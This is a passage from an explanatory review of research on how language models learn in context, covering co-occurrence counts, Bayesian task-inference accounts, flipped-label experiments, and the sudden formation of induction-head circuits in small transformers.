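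The same phases appeared in transformers, Mamba, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. Michaelov and colleagues trained small versions of all three on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from any two of these models correlated at 0.93 or higher. Since the architectures differ so much, the order of the phases probably comes from the prediction task and the text rather than any particular circuit. However, the test words came from single sentences, which leave little earlier text to learn from. Even for these words, up to half the variance in the largest models remains unexplained.

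Other researchers look for count-like predictions inside the network. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) extracts rules such as "Vancouver … speaks → English" directly from the attention weights. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) identifies parameters that are necessary and sufficient for a model's bigram predictions. This begins to connect the statistical and circuit explanations, but only for the simplest counts.

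### Why an invented pairing has no count

Nguyen's rules can't cover in-context learning, as two prompts with invented words show. The next word should be "tavo" in "blick tavo, dreen mosk, blick" and "mosk" in "blick mosk, dreen tavo, blick". If each invented word is a single token that never occurs in the training text, any rule that keeps one of them has no matches and divides zero by zero. A rule that drops them all or replaces them with wildcards depends only on the commas, which are the same in both prompts, so it makes the same prediction for both and can't get both right.

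Real models can learn new pairings from the prompt. Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025), in *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, repeated an arbitrary pair of tokens in the prompt and then gave the first token alone. Six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters learned to predict the second token with 90–100% accuracy, after different numbers of repetitions. This is an easy test, since each prompt contains only one pair. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses harder prompts that describe small invented languages, with rules such as a suffix "-qw" for the past tense. Eight training corpora were searched, and for most of these rules, no part of the correct continuation was the most likely next token in any of them.

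Training text can still teach a model to use new pairings, because when a word recurs in a text, the word that followed it last time often follows it again. One could count how often this happens, but the count would describe a relation between two positions in the text, regardless of which words are there, and Nguyen's patterns can't represent "the same token as before".

### What a bag of words can learn

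The opening capitals prompt is different because "Egypt" and "Cairo" do occur together in the training text. Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, gave LLaMA 2 prompts with six countries and their capitals, followed by a seventh country. The model named the seventh capital 96% of the time when it was also the country's largest city, but only 58% of the time when it wasn't. Three of the six example capitals weren't their country's largest city, so the prompt made clear that the answer should be the capital. For US states, the figures were 84% and 69%. Larger cities tend to appear more often in text, so these gaps suggest that counts play some part.

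Could co-occurrence be enough by itself? Wibisono and Wang studied this with the continuous bag of words, or CBOW, a language model that predates transformers. It predicts a missing word from the other words in the sentence and ignores their order:

$$p(x_i = k \mid \text{the other words}) \propto \exp\left(\frac{u_k \cdot \sum_{j \neq i} v_{x_j}}{I-1}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the number of words in the sentence, and $u$ and $v$ are vectors that the model learns for every word. Each surrounding word raises or lowers the score of every candidate.

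Suppose every training sentence contains one country, its capital and some random filler words. Wibisono and Wang prove that a CBOW model that minimises squared error on these sentences will complete a prompt of country–capital pairs correctly, provided the prompt isn't too long. If the supply of filler words is unlimited, the condition is

$$2\ell + 1 < \frac{K(S-1)^2}{(S-2)^2}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $K$ the number of pairs in the vocabulary and $S$ the length of a training sentence. With ten pairs and eight-word sentences, the right-hand side is 13.6, so the model can handle up to six examples.

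The limit arises because "Cairo" gets its high score from the presence of "Egypt" in the prompt, while the examples add nothing useful. Too many examples outweigh "Egypt", and the model predicts a filler word instead. Predicting "Cairo" would count as in-context learning in a few-shot test, but the model is recalling a pairing from its weights.

The examples start to matter when a country has two partners, such as a capital and a currency. If each training sentence contains two country–capital pairs or two country–currency pairs, capitals occur alongside other capitals, so "Athens" and "Beijing" in the prompt favour "Cairo" over "pound". Wibisono and Wang prove this for squared error. In experiments with the usual training loss, accuracy was 100% when some sentences had two pairs and others had fewer. The model had to guess between the capital and the currency when sentences had at most one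 pair and the filler words did not indicate the topic. Filler words specific to one topic raised accuracy to as much as 100%.

Oddly, accuracy with the usual loss was close to zero when every sentence had the same number of pairs. Wibisono and Wang attribute this to the loss function and consider such a corpus unrealistic.

They also stress that a transformer needn't learn these tasks the same way, and one of their experiments suggests that it doesn't. They trained a CBOW model and a five-layer transformer on a corpus where capitals could appear anywhere in the sentence, but three-letter Olympic country codes always came straight after the country. With one to five examples in the prompt, CBOW named 65–82% of the capitals, while the transformer never got above 34%. The transformer scored 77–100% on the country codes, which were laid out the same way in the training text and the prompt.

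### Where order matters

Bag-of-words models fail when the answer depends on word order. Suppose the task is to repeat the first of three tokens. The answer is "moth" for "moth lamp fern" and "lamp" for "lamp moth fern", but the two inputs are identical to a model that ignores order. Wibisono and Wang trained transformers on this task. A one-layer transformer scored 30% without positional information and 100% with it. A five-layer transformer without it reached 89%, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, and deeper layers can use this to work out the order. But even the best of these models scored zero when the first tokens in the test sequences had never come first in training.

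The experimenters then trained one-layer transformers on sentences such as "moth lamp moth fern cup fern" and tested them on pairs of words that hadn't appeared together in training. With learned position information, accuracy was 97–100%. It fell to zero when they added one stray token to each training sentence, at any point except the end. The model had learned to predict the stray token after five clean tokens such as "moth lamp moth fern cup", because every training sentence contained a stray token and none ended with it. Accuracy was 95–100% when the stray tokens instead came in blocks of three that left each group of words intact.

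In two further tests, no transformer got more than 1% right. In the first, the training sentences consisted only of groups like "moth lamp moth". When the prompt showed groups like "moth lamp lamp", the models still repeated the first word of the last group instead of the second. In the second test, each six-word training sentence began with one member of a pair and ended with the other, with four filler words between them. The prompt then placed the pairs side by side, as in "Greece Athens China Beijing Egypt". The models failed even though the two members of a pair had appeared together in every training sentence. Wibisono and Wang prove that an ideal model answers "Athens" here instead of "Cairo", because in training the sixth word was always the partner of the first.

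### Counts in larger language models

These corpora are tiny and artificial. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They paired related phrases from questions and answers and counted how often each pair occurred in the same training document, however far apart. For trivia questions, the counts had a rank correlation of more than 0.35 with the probabilities the models gave to the answers. For translation and grade-school maths, they found no significant correlation.

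Yet once the models were large enough, performance in all four areas tested generally improved with the number of related phrase pairs in the training text. More relevant text can apparently help a model translate even if the model doesn't reproduce the frequencies in that text. Larger models also produced more translated phrase pairs that appeared in no training document. The prompts contained no worked examples, so these results concern what models learn from the training text, not few-shot learning.

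Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026), in *Copy First, Translate Later*, tested few-shot translation in a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained on nine languages. Each prompt gave five word translations and then a new word. Early in training, the model often just copied the new word or one of the examples, and these copies made up 56% of its outputs at their peak. After about 11 billion training tokens, it first translated words that share no tokens with their translations. An overactive copying circuit would explain the early errors, whereas corpus counts give no obvious reason to repeat a German word where the prompt asks for a French one.

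### From frequency to the right answer

Statistical accounts explain more when researchers change the counts and see whether behaviour changes with them. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The prompt doesn't give the countries' areas, so a model has to rely on facts stored in its weights, or it could guess by naming the country it has seen more often or the one in a particular position in the question.

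To tell these strategies apart, Chan, Huang and colleagues used a regression to predict the model's choice at each checkpoint from three features: how often each country had appeared so far in training, its position in the question, and its true area. They removed one feature at a time and recorded how much worse the regression did. They asked every question in both orders, so a preference for a country wouldn't look like a preference for a position.

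The small models, with 163 million parameters, were trained on ordinary text plus varying amounts of correct area comparisons. All of them relied on frequency first, and this reliance peaked at step 200. When comparisons made up 0.01% of the data or less, the models then settled on choosing by position and never learned to compare areas. At 0.1%, they chose by position for a while, then began to use true area at about step 2,500. At 1%, they skipped the position strategy and were using true area within the first 1,000 steps.

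Country names in natural text roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which the second most common item appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. In the training text for OLMo-2, an open family of language models, "China" appears 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million. When the experimenters selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker. It nearly disappeared when they also evened out the added comparisons, and in that case the models learned the correct comparison earliest.

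OLMo-2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, which had no added comparisons, went through the frequency and position phases in the same order. On country areas, only the 13- and 32-billion-parameter models went on to use the true values. The researchers also tested the largest model on 18 versions of the task, with subjects such as GDP and birth years. At its first public checkpoint, the model relied mainly on frequency in 15 of them, including eight of the nine versions where the correct answer was the smaller value. In those nine, the more common name is usually wrong.

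The experiments with altered text are good evidence that the distribution of names causes the frequency phase in small models. They don't fully isolate the effect of names, because selecting text to even out the countries also changes its topics, for example by removing a lot of American politics. For the large models, the evidence is observational. It's unclear what produces the preference for a position, and Chan, Huang and colleagues suggest checking whether it relies on the kind of retrieval that induction heads perform.

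## Few-shot prompts as inference about a hidden task

When the training text links a word to several others, the examples in a few-shot prompt show which relation to apply. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that a language model uses the examples to infer a hidden task, and that it learns to do this because ordinary documents have hidden topics.

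### Documents with a hidden concept

A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that infers that a document is a biography can predict a nationality after "Albert Einstein was". Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept. The prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was" gives evidence for the same concept even though it isn't a biography, and a model that infers the concept should answer "Polish".

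If the model fits its training distribution perfectly, its prediction is a weighted average over concepts:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

The first factor is the probability of what comes next under a given concept. The second is the posterior, the probability of that concept given the prompt, computed with Bayes' rule. The resulting predictor is a memorising one because it is limited to the kinds of document that occur in training.

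For example, suppose the training text contains lists of countries with their capitals and, three times as often, lists of countries with their largest cities. A list of capitals gives the capital 80% of the time and mistakenly gives the largest city 20%, and a list of largest cities does the reverse. The prompt is "Australia: Canberra, Turkey: Ankara, Brazil: Brasília, Canada:". None of these capitals is its country's largest city, so each demonstration multiplies the odds of the capitals task by 0.8/0.2 = 4.

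| Demonstrations read | Probability of the capitals task | Probability of "Ottawa" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The last column comes from the formula above. After one demonstration, it is 0.57 × 0.8 + 0.43 × 0.2 = 0.54, and it approaches 0.8 with more demonstrations. "Greece: Athens" would have changed nothing, since Athens is both the capital and the largest city.

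### When the right concept wins

Real prompts are harder than this, because they don't look like training documents. Biographies almost never go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples can mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept can win anyway. In their theory, each document comes from a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain whose states are invisible but emit visible tokens. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. Let $S_n$ be a prompt's $n$ examples, all drawn from one concept $\theta^*$. As $n$ grows,

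$$\arg\max_y\, p(y\mid S_n, x_{\text{test}}) \;\to\; \arg\max_y\, p_{\text{prompt}}(y\mid x_{\text{test}})$$

so the model's top answer becomes the best possible one. This holds if, for every rival concept $\theta$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} KL_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta) \;>\; \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{start}} + \epsilon^{\theta}_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side is the average evidence, in nats, that the $k$ tokens of one example provide against the rival. The right side is an upper bound on the misleading evidence from the joins. In the cities example, a demonstration drawn from a list of capitals provides 0.83 nats on average. If the inequality holds, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. Both input and answer tokens provide evidence, so longer examples help. Under some extra conditions, even if some rivals are too similar to rule out, the remaining error still falls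 roughly in proportion to 1/$k$.

The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in that distribution. The token that separates examples, such as a line break, must not be much more likely under one concept than another. The start of each example must also resemble the text that follows a separator in training, and every token and transition must be possible under the prompt's concept.

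To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated a synthetic dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens from five hidden Markov models. They trained transformers and LSTMs (recurrent networks without attention) on it. Few-shot accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. With a 50-token vocabulary and 64 examples of ten tokens each, accuracy was 60% for a four-layer transformer, 85% for a 16-layer transformer and 96% for an LSTM.

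When the training documents all came from one hidden Markov model, adding examples to the prompt didn't help. Training on random transitions didn't produce in-context learning either, so exposure to varied sequences isn't enough. The four-layer transformer also failed on prompts from concepts absent from its training data, as one would expect of a memorising predictor. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%.

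### What the account predicts about labels

Researchers have tested this account mostly by changing the labels in few-shot prompts. Suppose reviews in the training text carry the expected label, "positive" or "negative", 90% of the time, and one document in 10,000 swaps the two labels. Each correct label in the prompt then multiplies the odds of the usual labelling by nine, and each wrong one divides them by nine. If the labels are random, these factors roughly cancel, so the model should keep to the usual labelling. If every label is flipped, the reversed labelling should become more likely than the usual one after five demonstrations.

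These predictions depend heavily on the prior. If no training document reverses the labels, no number of flipped examples can make the reversed labelling the most probable one. If some documents assign labels at random, 16 demonstrations with eight correct labels favour that explanation over the usual labelling by about 3,500 to one, so random labels should hurt performance unless such documents are very rare. Nobody knows these priors for real training text, so it is possible to fit the account to many results after the fact.

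### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in few-shot prompts with random ones from the same label set. They tested six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. The random labels typically lowered performance by 0–5 points, averaging 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

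Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus reduced it by 3–16 points in most settings. Using random English words as labels reduced it by 5–16 points when the model predicted the most probable label for the input, but by at most 2 points when it predicted the label that made the input most probable.

The small effect of random labels fits inference about a known task, since the inputs and the set of labels identify the task even when the pairings are wrong. But this evidence is limited because some models were barely better than guessing on many classification datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

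Min and colleagues also made every label wrong. GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of the demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks, but lost nearly 10 points on classification. With the invented numbers above, 16 wrong labels would favour a reversed labelling by nearly two quadrillion to one. Either GPT-J assigns almost no prior probability to reversed labellings, or it weights labels much less than an ideal reasoner would.

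### Flipped and meaningless labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that small models ignored flipped labels, while large ones could follow them. This held across five model families, including GPT-3 and PaLM. The ability to learn meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" also emerged mainly with scale. Model size plays no role in the theory of Xie and colleagues, because they assume a perfect fit to the training distribution. Even models that can follow flipped labels may not follow them well. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones.

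Pan and colleagues (2023) separated two abilities that these tests mix together. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) describes task recognition as identifying the set of possible labels without using the input-label pairings, and task learning as working out from the demonstrations which inputs go with which labels. When the labels are random, only task recognition can help the model. Replacing "negative" with "0" removes the label's meaning, so the model has to learn the pairing.

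Xie and colleagues' account covers task recognition directly. It covers task learning only if the model also learns a more general pattern from the training text, such as that similar inputs in a document get the same label. A model that relies on this pattern estimates the pairing of inputs with labels from the context, as a generalising predictor does.

### Label tests on recent models

In newer small models, the labels' usual meanings and the flipped demonstrations often influence answers about equally. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. With eight flipped demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct followed the flipped labels on 52–53% of film reviews. The prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment, which gave it further evidence for the usual labelling. Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic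 override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate must be zero because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) measured this balance in four Qwen3 models that hadn't been tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt had 12 labelled sentences, for example about animals and food. The margin is the log-probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. Half the sum of the margins with normal and flipped labels is the part of the margin due to the demonstrations, and half the difference is the part due to the labels' meanings.

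| Parameters | Margin, normal labels | Margin, flipped labels | Follows demonstrations | Follows meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The larger models respond more strongly both to what the labels mean (their prior) and to the demonstrations. They can follow flipped labels because their response to the demonstrations grows faster with model size. Instruction tuning made both responses about 2.5 times larger in the 4-billion-parameter model and hardly changed the ratio between them.

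The ability to learn flipped labels doesn't depend only on model size. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters learned them on some tasks. These models included some without attention, though attention-based models gained most from additional examples.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, found a much larger effect by changing which labels appear in the demonstrations. Models classified descriptions as "dog" or "cat" after eight demonstrations. When all eight labels were "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12% in six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 0 to 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog". When the demonstrations used five nonsense words as labels, the models in this test gave those words 42–67%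 of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%.

Liu argues that this contradicts Xie and colleagues, because varied nonsense should tell a Bayesian reasoner nothing about the task. How much the nonsense reveals depends on the reasoner's prior. A reasoner that has seen many tables in which one column draws on a fixed set of words would also guess another word from the set. The result does count against a version of the theory in which the demonstrations select only familiar, meaningful tasks.

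### Do real models update as Bayes' rule requires?

One can test a consequence of Bayesian prediction without knowing the prior. Suppose an urn has produced seven red balls in ten draws, so the add-one rule gives red a probability of 8/12, or 2/3, on the next draw. Now let the predictor invent the eleventh draw, add it to the record and predict the twelfth. If the invented ball is red, which has probability 2/3, the prediction rises to 9/13. Otherwise it falls to 8/13. The average is still 2/3, because invented data contain no new information. This is the martingale property:

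$$p(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_{1:n}) \quad\text{for every } k$$

Any Bayesian predictor that treats observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter, must have this property.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested the Bayesian explanation on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models. The researchers gave the models 50 random 0s and 1s, let them continue the sequence, and compared the results with those of an ideal Bayesian predictor. Most models passed when they generated 25 more digits, with GPT-4 as the main exception, but deviations became more common when they generated 100. With 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records written in words.

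Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. They acknowledge that small errors accumulate over long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, 63% of 100-step continuations will contain at least one. They therefore kept most continuations short and made the tests robust to outliers. The failures on normally distributed numbers are thus stronger evidence than those on 100 digits.

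These results refute the claim that the models treat such data as exchangeable, but they are weaker evidence against Xie and colleagues' explanation. In a mixture of hidden Markov models, the order of tokens carries information, so even a perfect Bayesian predictor for such text can fail the martingale test.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models respond to order when they shouldn't, and measure how much this worsens their predictions. After 256 random symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss on the next symbol was only 0.020 bits higher than the ideal Bayesian predictor's when there were two possible symbols, and 0.039 bits higher when there were four. (One bit is 0.69 nats.) Chlon and colleagues mixed 1% of a uniform distribution into each prediction before scoring it. The excess loss was larger for noisy linear relationships,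 at 0.39 bits after 25 pairs of numbers and 0.13 after 100.

The two sets of results are compatible. Chlon and colleagues score predictions of the next symbol after given data, whereas Falck and colleagues let models continue from their own output, so small errors can compound.

Other researchers try to bring models closer to Bayesian behaviour. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that making a network ignore the order of its context doesn't guarantee the martingale property. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) treats the Bayesian behaviour of language models as approximate and filters out generated data that violate it.

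### Beyond a stored list of tasks

In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do more than a memorising predictor by having them complete repeated strings of random tokens, which are very unlikely to occur in any corpus. Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters got 93–100% right. In Xie and colleagues' terms, the concept would have to be as abstract as "this text repeats itself", the regularity that induction heads exploit.

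However, the ability is uneven. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, completed a repeated ten-token pattern 99.9% of the time, but only 71% when each copy contained ten different stray tokens. It scored 90% when it had to pick out the last word in a list of four, and 22% when it had to pick out the second.

It also copied rare tokens less reliably. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token is from its position in the tokenizer's vocabulary, where common strings tend to come first. The correlation between position and accuracy was −0.76. During training, copying appeared between steps 512 and 1,000 and developed first for common tokens. The gap between common and rare tokens narrowed by step 4,000 but never closed.

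Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is more than memorisation but less than a symbolic algorithm that works the same way for any token. The frequency result isn't clear evidence against an induction circuit. Ordinary whole words did better than tokens from every part of the vocabulary tested, so part of the difference may come from word fragments and odd strings. A copying circuit could also work less well on rare tokens because the network has learned poorer vectors for them.

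A model should recognise an unusual task more or less easily depending on the distribution of its training tasks. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, compare light-tailed distributions of tasks with heavy-tailed ones, in which extreme tasks are more common. Under a standard normal distribution, a task five units from the centre has a density of about 0.0000015. Under Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, its density is about 2,800 times higher, so a prompt needs to contain about 8 nats less evidence for it.

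Heavy tails therefore help with selecting the right task, especially when test tasks differ from training tasks, but they make generalisation worse when training data are scarce. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between the loss on new tasks and the loss on the training tasks. For $N$ training tasks, the main bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, but they prove it only for failure probabilities of at least $Ne^{-q}$, where $q$ is the order of the highest moment of the task distribution known to be finite. Heavier tails mean a smaller $q$. With 1,000 tasks and $q = 20$, the bound can hold with a failure probability as low as 0.000002. With $q = 5$, $Ne^{-q}$ is 6.7, so the bound doesn't apply, because a probability can't exceed 1. Their experiments used numerical sequences, so they don't show how large the trade-off is for language.

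### How a network might do it

Xie and colleagues' theory doesn't require any particular mechanism, and their LSTMs did well without attention heads. The theory leaves open whether a transformer represents the probabilities of several tasks or arrives at similar predictions another way. Function-vector heads are one place to look for such a representation, since they carry a summary of the task. Small transformers trained on Markov chains can also contain a circuit that retrieves a stored source.

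Yang, Cho and Inoue looked for separate attention heads that handle task recognition and task learning. They scored each head for recognition by how much of its output concerns the set of possible labels, and for learning by how strongly that part of the output favours the right label. In Llama 3 8B, the two groups overlapped little. The top 10% of induction heads ranked around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning. This suggests that induction heads do more to restrict the answer to the labels in the prompt than to choose among them, which would fit the way Liu's models kept answering with nonsense words.

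Gao and Gao traced a circuit that chooses among meaningless labels. In Qwen3-4B, about twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the position of the label that follows it. At the query, about ninety later heads compare the new sentence's class with these stored classes and copy the matching labels. They work like induction heads that match classes instead of tokens. This looks more like retrieving similar examples than weighing hypotheses about the task.

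When the labels are meaningful words, most of their meaning's influence comes from outside this circuit. Other heads suppress that influence, and their combined effect grows from 1.7 nats in the smallest Qwen3 model to 4.0 in the largest. A theory that describes only the overall prior over tasks wouldn't distinguish the influence from its suppression.

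## Image and label sequences with clustered and rare classes

In the flipped-label tests, information in the prompt competes with information stored in the model's weights. Training on text determines how much the model relies on each, but text has so many regularities that it is hard to tell which ones matter. Chan and colleagues therefore built a small image task where they could change one property of the training data at a time.

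### One task, two ways to solve it

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence contains eight images, each followed by its label (a number), and then a ninth image. A 12-layer transformer has to predict the ninth label. Every character keeps the same label throughout training.

In a bursty sequence, the ninth image's character appears three times among the first eight images. The model can find the right label by looking it up in the context or recalling it from its weights. Another character also appears three times, so picking the most frequent label doesn't work. The other sequences contain random characters, so the model nearly always has to recall the label from its weights.

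The in-context test shows the model four images of each of two characters that never occurred in training, with the labels 0 and 1 randomly assigned to the characters. It measures few-shot accuracy rather than how much the loss falls over the course of a text, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. The in-weights test uses the training labels, and the character in the ninth image, which the model must label, does not appear in the first eight. Random guessing is then right about once in 1,600 tries.

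### What tips the balance

Burstiness and a large number of classes both favoured in-context over in-weights learning, and the model needed both to learn in context. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context accuracy rose as the number of classes grew from 100 to 1,600. It rose again with 12,800 classes, which Chan and colleagues made by rotating and flipping the characters. This last increase is harder to interpret because a symmetrical character looks the same after flipping but gets a new label.

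Giving a character several labels also helped, as long as it kept one label within each sequence, because the model then needed the context to determine which label applied. More surprisingly, in-context learning was stronger when the model saw 20 different drawings of each character than when it saw the same drawing every time, because the variation hindered memorising more than it hindered matching.

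In these experiments, a model that was good at one kind of learning did poorly at the other. Chan and colleagues produced one model that did both by making some classes much more common than others. They gave the class of rank $x$ a frequency proportional to $1/x^\alpha$, so $\alpha = 0$ makes all classes equally common and $\alpha = 1$ gives the usual Zipfian distribution. The table shows the effect on 12,800 classes.

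| Exponent α | Share of the ten most common classes | In-context learning | In-weights learning of those ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | strong | none |
| 1 | 29% | strong | strong |
| 2 | 94% | lost | strong |

At an exponent of 1, the ten most common classes appear often enough for the model to memorise them, while 71% of the data still comes from classes that it can't memorise. Accuracy on those rarer classes stayed at chance in the in-weights test at every exponent. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, although the best value for a model may depend on how it is trained.

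Architecture also matters, since recurrent networks of the same size, including LSTMs, never beat chance on the in-context test. But in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, an LSTM did better than the transformers. A likely reason is that their prompts used concepts from the training data, which a network only has to recognise, whereas it has to retrieve labels for new characters from the context.

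Even among transformers, the outcome depends on network size as well as the data. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, reran the task with different network sizes. Enlarging the image encoder's output from 64 to 512 numbers almost eliminated in-context learning and greatly improved in-weights learning. They suspect that a model ignores the context when a single image already carries enough information. Their modified architecture, which encodes the context and the query separately, learned in both ways under all the conditions they tried.

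### The same effects in two layers

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) replaced the images with noisy copies of random vectors, one vector per class. The network had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. Each sequence contained eight items, each with one of 32 possible labels. Burstiness, the number of classes, within-class variation and a Zipfian distribution had the same effects as with images.

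Reddy suggests that memorisation and in-context learning compete during training, and whichever brings the loss close to zero first removes the pressure to learn the other. More classes and more variation slow down memorisation, while more copies of the queried class in the context speed up in-context learning. With Zipfian data, the network memorises the common classes early, but the rare ones keep the loss up until the network learns to use the context. After that, little loss remains to drive further memorisation.

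In-context accuracy first rose slowly and then jumped. To see what changed inside the network, Reddy tracked four measures:

| Measure | When it rises |
|---|---|
| Probability of predicting any label that is in the context | Slowly, before the jump |
| Attention from the query to all labels in the context (layer 2) | Slowly, before the jump |
| Attention from each token to the one before it (layer 1) | At the jump |
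| Attention from the query to the correct label (layer 2) | At the jump |

During the slow phase, the network learns to guess among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32, which raises accuracy from 3% to 12.5%. At the jump, the previous-token head and the induction head form together.

Reddy then replaced both attention layers with a hand-built induction head with only two adjustable numbers, which set the strength of attention to the previous token and the strength of matching. Training it with the same kind of classifier reproduced the jump and all the effects of the data. An induction head is therefore enough to explain these results, although larger networks might use something else.

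### Why the circuit forms suddenly

Reddy explains the jump with a simplified formula for the loss. Let $N$ be the number of labels in the context and $L$ the number of possible labels. The network learns three quantities: $a$ is how strongly each label attends to the item before it, $b$ is how strongly the query matches that item, and $c$ is how well the classifier reads labels. Then

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

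$$z = c\,\frac{e^y-1}{e^y+2N}, \qquad z' = c\,\frac{e^y}{e^y+2N}, \qquad y = b\,\frac{e^a}{e^a+N}$$

With 32 labels and all three quantities at zero, the loss is log 32, or 3.47. While $c$ is zero, changing $a$ or $b$ has no effect, because $z$ and $z'$ stay at zero. Raising $c$ rules out the 24 labels that aren't in the context, which lowers the loss towards log 8, or 2.08. A larger $b$ then lowers the loss further, and once $b$ has grown, so does a larger $a$. Each improvement makes the others more useful, so the loss drops suddenly.

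If every possible label appears in the context, $L$ equals $N$ and the last term vanishes. Raising $c$ then has no initial benefit, so the network should have difficulty starting to learn. When Reddy trained the simplified induction head on such data, only two of six runs learned to use the context.

The four measures show what changes together, but they don't identify what delays the circuit's formation. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, investigated the delay by intervening throughout training. They trained two-layer transformers on images with random labels and supplied parts of the circuit in finished form from the start. Supplying only perfect attention to the previous token didn't remove the jump. But when they supplied everything except matching, or everything except copying the label to the output, the missing part developed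 along a fairly smooth curve.

A product of three numbers shows why. Suppose a network's loss is half the squared difference between this product and 1. If all three numbers start at 0.1, the slope for each is about 0.01. If two are already at 1 and the third is still at 0.1, the slope for the third is 0.9, about 90 times as steep.

The same interventions show which properties of the data affect which parts of the circuit. More classes delayed matching but not copying, while more labels delayed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the jump in the full network.

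### In-context learning can fade

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps and found that in-context accuracy rose and then declined. This happened even when every training sequence was bursty, so the model could always get the correct label from the context. The training loss kept falling, so monitoring it would not have revealed the decline.

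More classes raised the peak and slowed the decline. A Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 delayed the peak and made the decline gentler. Extra drawings per character raised the peak but made the decline steeper, and adding layers had no consistent effect. Penalising large weights could stop the decline for as long as training ran, but those models learned little or nothing in their weights.

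The theory of Bryan Chan and colleagues, with its gate between an in-weights and an in-context predictor, explains some of this. For each input, the gate picks the predictor with the lower error. After $n$ examples of a class with $C$ possible labels, the main term in the bound on the in-weights predictor's excess loss is

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\log n}{n}$$

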